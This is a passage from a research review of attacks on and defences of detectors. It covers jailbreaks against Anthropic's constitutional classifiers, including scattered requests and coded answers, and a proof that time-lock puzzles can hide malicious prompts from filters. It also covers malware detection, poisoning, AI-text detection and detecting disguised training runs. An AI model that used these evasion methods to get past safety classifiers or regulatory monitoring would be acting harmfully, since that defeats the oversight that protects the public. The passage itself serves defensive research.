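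Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version aimed at chemical weapons. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, within the margin of error, and required 23.7% more computing. In an automated test that included kinds of disguise absent from the training data, it blocked over 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the test used a fixed set of jailbreaks, and the researchers had chosen the thresholds partly by how many jailbreaks from the same collection the filter caught.

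Adaptive attackers broke a version of the system in a public challenge in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that accompanied the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of the four had found a universal jailbreak, and another came close. The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers as attacks came in.

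Further testing exposed weaknesses in the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request through harmless text, so that the prompt classifier missed it but the chatbot put it back together. Others had the chatbot answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. These disguises also made the chatbot less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

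The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with its prompt. To save money, they then had a cheap classifier screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final system, a linear probe does the screening. It computes a weighted sum of numbers the chatbot already produces while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing to run.

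Paid testers attacked each system to try to get answers to eight questions. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attack queries | Serious breaches | Breaches per million queries | Real traffic refused | Cost relative to the older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
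| Older system: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Four of the attacks on the older system and one on the exchange classifier worked on all eight questions. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no attack on the final system worked on all eight.

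The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker than it looks in the table. At the older system's breach rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate, which is better evidence of an improvement. But the questions, payments and protected models varied between tests. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside that programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

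The low refusal rates are more convincing. Cunningham and colleagues set the older system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and both refused a smaller share of Anthropic's own traffic. One set of real conversations was evidently a good guide to another, as it was for Tehabsim and colleagues.

These results aren't directly comparable with the 71–94% success rates against the four prompt injection filters. An injection succeeds if the agent takes one unwanted action, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on a whole set of questions. On the easiest question alone, more than 30 submissions in the prototype test got a reasonably detailed answer. Anthropic's classifiers are also much larger, check answers as well as prompts, and look for a few dangerous subjects, such as chemical weapons, where a recipe is harmful whoever asks for it. Injection filters have to detect instructions,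 such as one to send an email, that are harmful only in some contexts.

Broad training data seems to be part of the explanation. Sharma and colleagues varied one factor at a time and found that, at the same false positive rate, classifiers caught more attacks when they were larger or trained on more data, and generally also when the data included more kinds of disguise. These comparisons used fixed attacks, however, so they don't show how much each change helps against an attacker who adapts.

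### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no filter much faster than the model can catch every malicious prompt.

Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a standard design, the solver must find the remainder when 2 raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by N, the product of two secret primes. If N = 77 and t = 10, someone who doesn't know the primes starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut, because the remainders repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. Since 2¹⁰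 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With enormous primes and a large t, the puzzle's maker still gets the answer quickly, while everyone else is assumed to have no faster method than doing all t squarings.

An attacker can use the puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt:

1. Start with a program G that writes harmless prompts, making many random choices of wording as it goes.
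2. Lock the harmful request in a puzzle, and use the resulting string of random-looking bits to make G's choices. The prompt then reads like any other that G might write.
3. The language model works backwards from the wording to the bits, solves the puzzle and follows the request.

A filter with too little compute to solve the puzzle can't tell these malicious prompts from G's ordinary ones. If it passes 99% of the harmless prompts, it also passes about 99% of the malicious ones, however its developers trained it. The argument requires G to have many possible prompts, since otherwise the wording couldn't carry enough information.

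Ball and colleagues also proved versions that defeat slower filters, including any whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In another, the model has a public key that even the filter knows, and the proof assumes that secure public-key encryption is possible. Both require a model that cooperates with attackers.

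Checking the answers doesn't always solve the problem. If time-lock puzzles exist, a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This result applies where harm is hard to recognise because the filter can't measure it directly. An answer classifier can still learn to recognise a plain recipe for a weapon, even if the prompt was perfectly disguised.

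These theorems show that suitable models exist, but they don't establish that today's chatbots are among them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model's behavior in their main proof may be contrived, since it has to decode and solve puzzles hidden in ordinary prose, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The scattered requests that got past Anthropic's prompt classifier are a rough practical parallel, because the chatbot also reconstructed something the classifier had missed.

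The main theorem is also limited to filters that use much less compute than the model and can't access its internal computations when a prompt arrives. The probe in Anthropic's final system uses little compute, but it reads the results of the chatbot's own computations, so the proof doesn't rule out that such a probe could detect a hidden request once the model had decoded it.

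## Does training on known attacks make a detector robust?

When an attack gets past a detector, the detector's developers usually add it to the training data. This restored the performance of two spam filters that Lowd and Meek had attacked, but the researchers never searched for new ways to disguise spam from the retrained filters. How robust such a detector is depends on whether its developers only collected old attacks or also generated new ones during training.

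### Collected attacks and generated attacks

Suppose a filter flags every message that scores above 0, and a spam message scores 2. Adding word A lowers the score by 3 and adding word B lowers it by 2.5, so spammers add A. In fixed augmentation, the engineers collect a thousand of these messages, label them as spam and retrain the filter. The weight of A falls to zero. Spammers then switch to B, which brings the score to −0.5.

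In adversarial training, the training program itself searches for the best disguise for a spam message, and it repeats the search every time the filter's weights change. Once the filter catches one disguise, the program finds another, and it continues until no word in its dictionary gets the message through. By then, the filter has trained on disguises that no spammer has used yet.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single objective. The developer chooses the weights θ that

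minimise E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum taken over all δ in S.

Here x is an example with label y, δ is a change to x, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, which is large when the model is confidently wrong, and E is the average over the training distribution. The formula expresses the leader's problem in the Stackelberg game, assuming the follower always makes the most harmful reply.

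The inner loop searches for the maximum by attacking the current model. Mądry and colleagues worked with images and let the attacker change each pixel by at most ε. Their inner loop starts from a random point within that limit and repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, it brings any pixel that has passed the limit back within it. The outer loop searches for the minimum by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The inner loop then attacks the adjusted model.

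Fixed augmentation doesn't generate new attacks as the model's weights change, so the model can lower its loss by learning to recognise the particular attacks in its training set. Retraining in rounds is a compromise, because the attacks are updated between rounds but not during them. When Ren and colleagues retrained their text detector this way, the attacker needed more attempts as the rounds went on but still succeeded.

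If the loss is small for every change in S, no allowed attack can work. In practice, the inner loop finds a harmful change without proving that it is the worst one. To check whether the loop was missing much more harmful changes, Mądry and colleagues ran it on several images, using 100,000 random starting points for each. The final losses for each image were similar, so they concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better.

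Their trained network classified over 89% of handwritten digits correctly under white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the figure was 46%. This was a large improvement over an ordinary network, which gets almost nothing right under such attacks, but more than half the photographs were still misclassified.

### Protection against one kind of change

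The guarantee covers only the changes in S. The spam filter trained against every word in its dictionary would still be unprepared for a spammer who put the message in a picture. A developer can add more kinds of change to S, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this can't always work.

Their proof uses a simple model in which each case has a label, +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are 10,000 weak features, and each is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 times the label. A single weak feature is almost useless, but their sum has an average of 300 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

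One attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is enough to move the average of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03 but hardly affects the strong feature. A detector that relies on the strong feature therefore resists this attacker. A second attacker can change any features by a total of 2, which is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but hardly affects the sum, so a detector that relies on the sum resists this attacker.

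No detector can resist both attackers. After the first attacker alters a positive case, its weak features look negative and its strong feature is still +1 in 95% of cases. Negative cases altered by the second attacker are statistically identical to these, so any rule that classifies one kind correctly misclassifies the other. The error rate averaged over the two attackers is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than guessing.

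Tramèr and Boneh also tested networks on real images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. A network trained against small changes to every pixel classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could also try larger changes to fewer pixels and use whichever attack worked on each image. It fell to 8.7% when the second attack was instead a slight rotation and shift of the image.

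Training on both kinds of attack raised these two figures to 61.1% and 65.7%. Both are still about 5 points below what separate networks achieved when each faced only the attack it had trained on. An attacker who combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes lowered the second figure from 65.7% to 56.0%, so even a detector trained on each kind of attack can be weaker against a combination of them. The computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of kinds of attack.

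Training on several attacks also failed on handwritten digits. The network learned to ignore pixel changes below a certain size, which protected it against small changes to every pixel. Ignoring those changes also made the gradient zero for the other attacks, so the inner loop couldn't find them. The network looked robust during training because the outer loop had lowered the loss by disabling the training attack, but attacks that didn't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 52%. Biggio and colleagues had seen the same false sign of robustness in their PDF detectors.

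### Overfitting to the training attacks

Generating new attacks doesn't prevent overfitting, because the attacks start from the same training examples each time. Rice, Wong and colleagues found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that, after a certain point, further adversarial training lowered the loss on attacked training images but raised it on attacked test images. Ordinary training of deep networks causes surprisingly little overfitting of this kind.

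One remedy is to stop training early and keep the weights from before accuracy on attacked test images began to fall. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, this reduced the error rate on those images from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, the original method of Mądry and colleagues matched the best newer ones, so some apparent progress in the field had come from comparing new methods with an overtrained older one.

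Early stopping recovers a few points of test accuracy, but a large gap between training and test accuracy remains. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks to resist two kinds of attack, and these reached 100% accuracy on their training images but only a little over 60% on attacked test images. Tramèr and Boneh suggested that the networks had memorised examples because the networks couldn't learn features that resisted both attacks. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robustness can require far more data than ordinary accuracy.

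### The cost on ordinary inputs

In the model with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the weak features are useful evidence, but the first attacker can control them. A detector can resist this attacker only by ignoring the weak features, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered cases from 99.9% to 95%.

The same thing happened in practice when Nasr and colleagues adversarially trained Gmail's file-type model. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) used unaltered photographs on which an ordinary network made no mistakes. An adversarially trained network got 74% of them right without an attack and 45% under attack.

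Adding known attacks to the training data doesn't always make a detector worse. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) added 1,033 altered malicious programs to a malware detector's training data, and its ROC AUC rose slightly, from 0.962 to 0.976. They called this adversarial training, but it seems closer to augmentation with a fixed set of examples, since every defence in their comparison used the same 1,033 programs. The AUC also doesn't show how well the detector performed at the low false positive rates that malware detection needs. And adding altered programs can hurt performance on other data. When Vieira and colleagues added obfuscated malware, their detector got much worse on another collection.

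Other researchers have recently tried to get a mathematical guarantee without the loss of accuracy. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) describes a method that adds random noise to groups of features, both in training and in use, and calculates how much the features would have to change to flip the verdict. It reports that the detector stayed accurate on unaltered files. Gimenez and colleagues had objected that earlier methods of this type significantly lowered accuracy and covered only small changes. The new method seems to answer the first objection, but the second still stands because malware authors don't have to keep their changes small.

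### A second model that looks for manipulation

Many researchers have proposed models that detect manipulated inputs, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them. A developer might add such a detector instead of training the original model to resist attacks if that training reduces the model's accuracy. Detecting tampering in a picture also sounds easier than working out what the picture originally showed.

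Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a system can either label an image or reject it. Call it robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2. Given an image z that may have been altered, the classifier works as follows:

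1. Run the system on z. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the system doesn't reject, and use that image's label.

If the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z, the search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of z, so it is within ε of x, where the system never gives a wrong label.

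The argument comes from error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer valid message. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε.

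However, nobody can carry out the search in step 2 for a large neural network, because there are too many images to check. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier does. Tramèr argued that this is unlikely. The construction needs no additional training data, and the evidence so far suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does.

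Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims of 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built. One detector claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr thought a weak test was a more likely explanation than an unannounced breakthrough, though the mismatch doesn't prove the claim false. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

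Adaptive tests could be weak too. One study reported that its detector worked well on handwritten digits altered by an adaptive attacker, but it allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest different digit. A capable attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

The theorem requires a measure of distance, so it doesn't directly cover malware or phishing, where the attacker can make any change that preserves the malware's function or the message's meaning. But two experiments from 2026 support the view that a second model gains little unless its developers train it against adaptive attacks.

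Borji studied detectors that flag an image if its internal features are far from those of the training images. Unusually, his attack altered an image until people could no longer recognise it but kept the classifier's label correct. In a pilot with five people, recognition of the most heavily altered images fell to 8%, while the classifier's confidence stayed high. Detectors that rely on that confidence flagged none of these images, and the feature-distance detector flagged all of them. Borji then changed the attack to minimise the feature distance as well. Detection fell from 100% to 0%, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. It worked just as well on a detector fitted to different data, so the attacker needed to know only the type of detector. An adversarially trained network was no more resistant to this attack than an ordinary one, because its training had covered only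 small changes meant to alter the label.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a system in which an ordinary classifier labels each image and a second model, the "verifier", estimates how likely that label is. The system rejects the image if the estimate is too low. The verifier is trained against adaptive attacks. An inner loop searches for small changes to the image that fool both models together, and the verifier then learns to recover the original label.

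They set the threshold to reject about 5% of unaltered images and attacked every detector directly. On CIFAR-10, 57.2% of successful attacks on the classifier also got past the verifier, compared with 98% to 100% for four simpler detectors. Without the adaptive training, the verifier's AUC fell from 0.8166 to 0.0098, and the share of attacks that got past it rose from 53.80% to 99.80%. An AUC that close to zero means nearly every manipulated image got a more trustworthy score from the verifier than nearly every unaltered one.

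The verifier did equally well against two attack methods it hadn't trained on, as long as they obeyed the same limit on how much each pixel could change. A third method instead limited the overall size of the change, so it could alter some pixels more. It got past the verifier 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on a collection of house numbers, but only 37.6% on a third collection. The limitation that Tramèr and Boneh described in 2019 was therefore still a serious problem in 2026. The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs was also a serious problem. The verifier classified 85.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier it started from. With the threshold set to reject only 1% of unaltered images, it caught 21.5% of the attacks.

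### Features that an attacker can only increase

*PAD* (2023) describes Android malware detectors that were trained on a mixture of attacks and withstood a set of attacks, including three practical ones. It suggests that hard-to-manipulate features may be key to detecting such attacks. Gimenez and colleagues based their defence on this idea.

A malware author can easily add things to a program but often can't remove them without the source code. Suppose 20 of a file's 100 text strings are suspicious. Adding 300 harmless strings would reduce a feature that measures the proportion of suspicious strings from 20% to 5%, but a feature that measures their count would stay at 20. A detector is monotonic if raising a feature never lowers the detector's score. If a detector is monotonic and the attacker can't lower any of its features, the attacker's changes can never turn a "malicious" verdict into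 a "harmless" one.

In the spam example, this rule would forbid negative weights, so no innocuous word could help a spammer. But the filter also couldn't use innocuous words as evidence that a message is legitimate, so it would produce more false alarms. The malware detectors also performed worse under this rule. With 40 features chosen by hand for being hard to reduce, a monotonic neural network had an AUC of 0.690, compared with 0.899 for an ordinary network with the same features.

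Gimenez and colleagues also proved that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic detector with suitably transformed features. The theorem doesn't provide the transformation, so their framework, ERDALT, learns one from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one system call with another that does the same job, the count of the first call falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, but their sum doesn't change. ERDALT's first layer is trained to compute weighted sums of the original features that none of the known attacks can lower, and a monotonic network calculates the score from those sums. If the training examples cover every change that the attacker can make to the features, and the layer meets its constraint exactly, the detector is provably robust. Otherwise it may fail against a change that isn't in the examples.

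Gimenez and colleagues tested the detectors by running eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had correctly flagged. A program counted as resistant only if none of the eight attacks succeeded within its one-minute limit.

| Detector | ROC AUC | Programs that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, standard features | 0.962 | 81.0% |
| Random forest with altered malware in training | 0.976 | about 95% |
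| Random forest using only features that known attacks never lowered | 0.952 | 100% |
| Random forest, 40 hand-picked features | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| ERDALT | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with altered malware in training | 0.855 | 100% |

ERDALT was about as robust as the random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on altered malware, but worse at ordinary detection. The simplest defence, which discarded every feature that a known attack had lowered, did better than ERDALT on both measures. ERDALT's two parts still worked better together than separately. Without the first layer, the monotonic network resisted only 71.5% of attacks, because an attacker can easily lower many of the standard features.

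Even a detector that resisted all 200 programs could have a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5%. More importantly, the defences learned from attacks made with the same software that Gimenez and colleagues used to test them. Gimenez and colleagues didn't report results for a kind of attack left out of training, so the experiment shows only that these detectors resist familiar attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke several prompt defences that had also done well against familiar attacks.

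### Five rounds against hidden training runs

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, left out whole families of attack. Their detector is meant to support rules on AI development, such as proposed requirements that developers report or limit large training runs. A regulator or cloud company would need to know whether a chip is training a model, running a finished one or doing something else, such as mining cryptocurrency. A developer who wanted to avoid the rules would have a reason to disguise the training.

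Once a second, the detector takes nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report, such as power use, temperature and memory use. It has no access to the model or its data. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, totaling about 117 chip-hours, and trained a random forest on features of short stretches of these recordings. It classified 98.2% of held-out stretches correctly.

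The detector needed training data from several kinds of chip. Detectors trained on one consumer chip were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. A detector trained on eight of the nine chip models was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work on the ninth.

In each round, they then designed new ways to disguise training, tested them on the current detector and retrained it on the results. After five rounds, they had 20 families of evasion. For the last column of the table, they left one family at a time out of the detector's training data and measured how often the detector caught it.

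| Round | Caught by the previous detector | Caught after training on the same families | Caught when the family was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, white-box | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The detector caught every family it had trained on, so testing only on those families would have made it look perfect. When Rahman and Tajdari left families out of training, it caught an average of 95.2% in the 18 families from the first four rounds. In the fifth round, the evader could examine the fourth-round detector, and the average for the two resulting families was 65%.

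One argument is that the defender has a lasting advantage because training takes about three times as much computation as running a model on the same amount of text. An evader can spread out the extra energy use or do less training, but can't eliminate it. This is a better reason for optimism than the detection rates, since it doesn't depend on which disguises were tested. However, the regulator would have to receive genuine readings, which would require tamper-resistant hardware. The tests also covered at most eight chips at a time and no evasion that used custom low-level code.

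False alarms could also be a problem. The detector had a false positive rate of 3.06%, so in a data centre with 10,000 chips and no training, it would flag about 300 of them at any moment. A regulator could raise the threshold, but would then miss more disguised training.

### What a held-out family can show

Leaving one family of attacks out of training tests whether a detector has learned more than the specific attacks it was trained on. The hidden-training detector evidently had, since it caught most disguises of a type absent from its training data. ERDALT's results can't show this, because the test attacks were the same kinds as the training attacks.

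But the same two researchers invented all 20 families, using the same software and the same knowledge of the detector. The four multi-chip families also include versions of earlier single-chip ones, so leaving out one of these related families still left similar examples in the training data. The 95.2% average therefore covers only disguises this team thought of and doesn't estimate how often the detector would catch someone else's.

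A low score on a held-out family is therefore more informative than a high one. The 43% score on one white-box family proves that the detector has a gap, while a score of 100% may only mean that the family resembled those used in training. Outsiders can find gaps that a single team or program misses, as participants in the prompt-injection contest did.

Rahman and Tajdari also did not test the final detector against a new white-box attack. They designed the fifth-round disguises against the fourth-round detector, so those disguises were a static test set for the final one. They acknowledge that more white-box rounds are needed to learn whether resistance keeps improving or whether an evader who can inspect the detector always wins. They have published the code for their disguises and invited other researchers to attack the detector.

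## What can defenders do after a detector is deployed?

Once a detector is in use, its developers can retrain it, send unfamiliar cases to people for review, or let it adjust to the inputs it receives. They can also change the system around it, for example by limiting what attackers can learn from its outputs. Some of these measures remove a weakness, but most only make it harder to exploit.

### Retraining

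Retraining can remove a known weakness, but only after developers have noticed it and collected labelled examples. Suppose attackers need *a* days to find a way past each new version of a detector, and developers then need *r* days to release the next version. Evasion works *r*/(*a* + *r*) of the time. If *a* is 3 and *r* is 30, that is 91% of the time. Cutting *r* to 7 lowers it to 70%. Keeping *r* at 30 but raising *a* to 30 lowers it to 50%, so slowing attackers can help as much as retraining faster.

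Developers often adapt more slowly than adversaries. Pangram took about two months to catch up with GPT-5.4. The coding agent needed roughly 150 verdicts to evade Pangram, and a program can collect that many in far less than two months.

Labels for malware are also slow to arrive, because an analyst has to take the program apart or run it in a sandbox. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied Windows malware from nine months of 2024. Each month, 27–50% of the malware families had not appeared in the previous month's data. They updated a detector every month with 500 newly labelled files and tested it on the following month's data. The detector caught an average of 70.3% of the malware at false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%, when nobody was trying to evade it.

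BitMind, a deepfake detection company, tries to get new examples faster by running a continuous competition in which some participants submit fakes from the latest generators and others submit detectors. Miyachi and Uys write that new generators enter the competition within hours, although the product is a fixed version that the company replaces from time to time. They tested successive versions on fakes from generators absent from the oldest version's training data. AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The newer versions may have trained on some of those generators, so this is evidence that fresh examples help, but not that the newest version will detect fakes from future generators.

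### Sending unfamiliar files to an analyst

A malware detector normally gives a verdict on every file, including files unlike anything in its training data. A drift detector looks for such files so that the main detector can abstain and an analyst can decide.

Transcend, a method from 2017, does this by comparing a new file with the training files in each class. It first measures how typical the file is of the class, for example by how far it lies on that class's side of the decision boundary. It then calculates a p-value, the share of the class's training files that are no more typical than the new one. A familiar file should have a high p-value for the class that the detector predicts and a low one for the other class. Transcend's successor, Transcendent, can therefore rank files by

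(p-value for the predicted class) × (1 − p-value for the other class).

Suppose the detector calls a file harmless, and the file's p-values are 0.40 for the harmless class and 0.05 for malware. Its score is 0.40 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.38. If the first p-value were 0.02, the score would be 0.019, and the file would be a good candidate for review. CADE, a later method, instead compresses each file into a short list of numbers and measures how far it lies from the average file in each class. It treats a file that is unusually far from both averages as drifted.

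Drift detectors are learned models too, so attackers can try to evade them. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks on a malware classifier combined with a drift detector, either CADE or Transcendent. Analysts reviewed the month's 500 most drifted files, so to evade detection, an altered malicious file had to be classified as harmless and stay out of those 500. The attacker knew 10% of the training data and used it to build substitute models.

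Larger changes to the malware usually made it easier to evade the classifier alone, but they could backfire when CADE was also in use. They pushed the malware past the decision boundary and into a region unlike any known harmless program, where CADE flagged it. Transcendent was less of an obstacle to some of these changes because it measures distance from the boundary, so it rates a file far on the harmless side as very typical even if no real program resembles it. Yang and colleagues report the combined success rates only in charts, but these show fairly clearly that a drift detector makes careless attacks fail and that a careful attacker can adapt to it.

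Review also takes a lot of work. In the experiment, the 500 files were 8% of that month's Windows files and 12% of the Android files. An attacker might be able to use up this review capacity by submitting many strange but harmless files, though the study didn't test that.

Yang and colleagues tested poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the data used for retraining. The attacker modifies harmless programs with the same changes that will later disguise malware, then uploads them to a public collection. Analysts correctly label them harmless, and the retrained classifier learns to associate the changes with harmless files. With the smallest changes to Windows files, 1,000 such programs raised the attack's success against the classifier alone from 77.7% to 85.5%. Against drift detectors like CADE, adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered overall success, because the model spread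 the similar files apart to distinguish them. The test assumed that every newly added training file came from the attacker, which is much worse than most defenders should expect.

### Learning from unlabelled submissions

Test-time adaptation adjusts a detector using the unlabelled inputs it receives, so defenders don't have to wait for labels. Ren and colleagues applied it to AI-written text, reasoning that people who use the same language model or humanizer will submit similar texts. They mention two professors who asked students to admit to forbidden AI use and got many replies with the phrase "sincerely apologize". The phrase is suspicious only because it appeared in so many replies.

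Their main method is positive-unlabelled learning, which needs labelled examples of only one class, in this case human writing. The unlabelled batch mixes human text, ordinary AI text and disguised AI text. The method looks for a rule that classifies as human all the known human texts and as little of the batch as possible.

Suppose a batch contains 400 human texts and 600 disguised AI texts. A rule that accepts all the human texts but misses 73% of the AI texts classifies 838 of the 1,000 as human. Another rule also accepts every known human text but classifies only 500 texts in the batch as human. If the human texts in the batch resemble the known ones, the second rule still accepts them, so it must be catching more AI texts. The lowest possible count for a rule that accepts all the human texts is 400, which it reaches only if it flags every AI text.

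The general argument is just as short. Let h, a and d be the shares of human, ordinary AI and disguised AI text in the batch, and let H(S), A(S) and D(S) be the shares of each that the rule classifies as human. The rule then classifies this share of the whole batch as human:

h·H(S) + a·A(S) + d·D(S).

The known human texts force H(S) to be 1, so the total is h + a·A(S) + d·D(S). It is lowest when A(S) and D(S) are both zero. This holds even if the training program isn't given h, a or d.

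Real detectors make errors and see limited samples, so Ren and colleagues used an algorithm that estimates the human share of the batch as it goes:

1. Train a classifier to separate the known human texts from the batch.
2. Find a range of scores so high that, presumably, only human texts reach it. If 50% of the known human texts are in this range but only 20% of the batch is, then about 20/50, or 40%, of the batch is human.
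3. Set aside the 40% of the batch that looks most human, treat the rest as AI text, and train again.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

The contest with the coding agent used 4,000 human abstracts as the known texts. The batch came from another 4,000 abstracts and their AI versions, with AI text making up 75% of the sentences. In a test on separate texts of the same kinds, the detector caught 93.3% of the AI text written to evade Pangram, compared with 27.0% for Pangram itself.

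Those two detectors differ in more than adaptation. Pangram is a general-purpose product that judged whole abstracts, while the adapted detector judged single sentences and had trained only on scientific abstracts. A fairer comparison is with the same small network trained in the ordinary way. In the third round of the contest, the ordinary version caught 49.2% of AI sentences and the adapted one caught 99%.

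Both versions also flagged about 10% of human sentences, judging by their balanced accuracy in that round. That error rate may be acceptable for estimating how common AI text is in a large collection, if the estimate corrects for it, but it is too high to justify accusing an author based on one flagged sentence.

Adaptation also helped with unfamiliar language models. On the RAID benchmark, a detector trained on text from a Llama chatbot caught 41% of the text from MPT, another open model, while an adapted detector caught 97%. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics chip.

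### When adaptation fails

The method assumes that some rule can separate human text from all the AI text, disguised or not, and that the human text in the batch resembles the known human text. In one RAID test, the known human texts were scientific abstracts and the texts in the batch were news. The adapted detector flagged 86% of the human news texts as AI, barely fewer than the 87% flagged by an ordinary detector.

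To deal with changes in human writing, Ren and colleagues reversed the roles, using freshly generated AI text as the labelled class and taking current human writing from the batch. This version wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences from both 2010 and 2020, whereas the ordinary detector's error rate nearly doubled between those years. However, the reversed version caught less AI text.

The batch must also contain enough text disguised in the same way for a pattern to emerge. Fairly small amounts were enough in the experiments, but a teacher with one essay has no batch. A company that receives thousands of submissions has one, but it would have to rebuild its software to update the detector continuously.

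The agent in the contest attacked adapted detectors, but Ren and colleagues kept each one fixed until the agent had beaten it, and only then supplied a new batch that included the winning disguise. So the adapted detector was no harder to fool in principle, and the protection came from adapting to the new disguise before classifying it. Ren and colleagues expect a detector that keeps changing to be harder to attack. That is plausible, but the contest didn't include an attacker who planned for the next batch.

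Such an attacker might disguise each text differently, so that no disguise becomes common enough for the detector to learn. An attacker who can fill much of the batch has more options. In the example above, suppose the attacker adds AI texts that look very human, until 30% of the batch falls in the top range of scores instead of 20%. The estimated human share rises from 40% to 60%, and the algorithm sets aside AI texts as if they were human. A malicious competitor could instead fill the batch with text that imitates real people whose writing is missing from the known human texts, which would make the detector more likely to flag those people's own work. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning may be a danger but did not test it.

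Test-time adaptation removes the attacker's advantage of moving last only when decisions can be delayed, as when a journal reviews a month's submissions together. If the detector classifies each input immediately, the first people to use a new evasion method can get through before the method appears in any batch.

### Adapting to drift and resisting attacks

A detector that keeps up with ordinary changes in malware may still be easy to evade. Li and colleagues tested this on AdvDA, the detector they updated with 500 labelled files a month. Part of its neural network turns each program into features, and another part uses those features to recognise malware. A third part is trained to distinguish this month's programs from older ones. Training steers the network towards features that help identify malware but don't reveal a program's age, so that old labels stay useful for new files.

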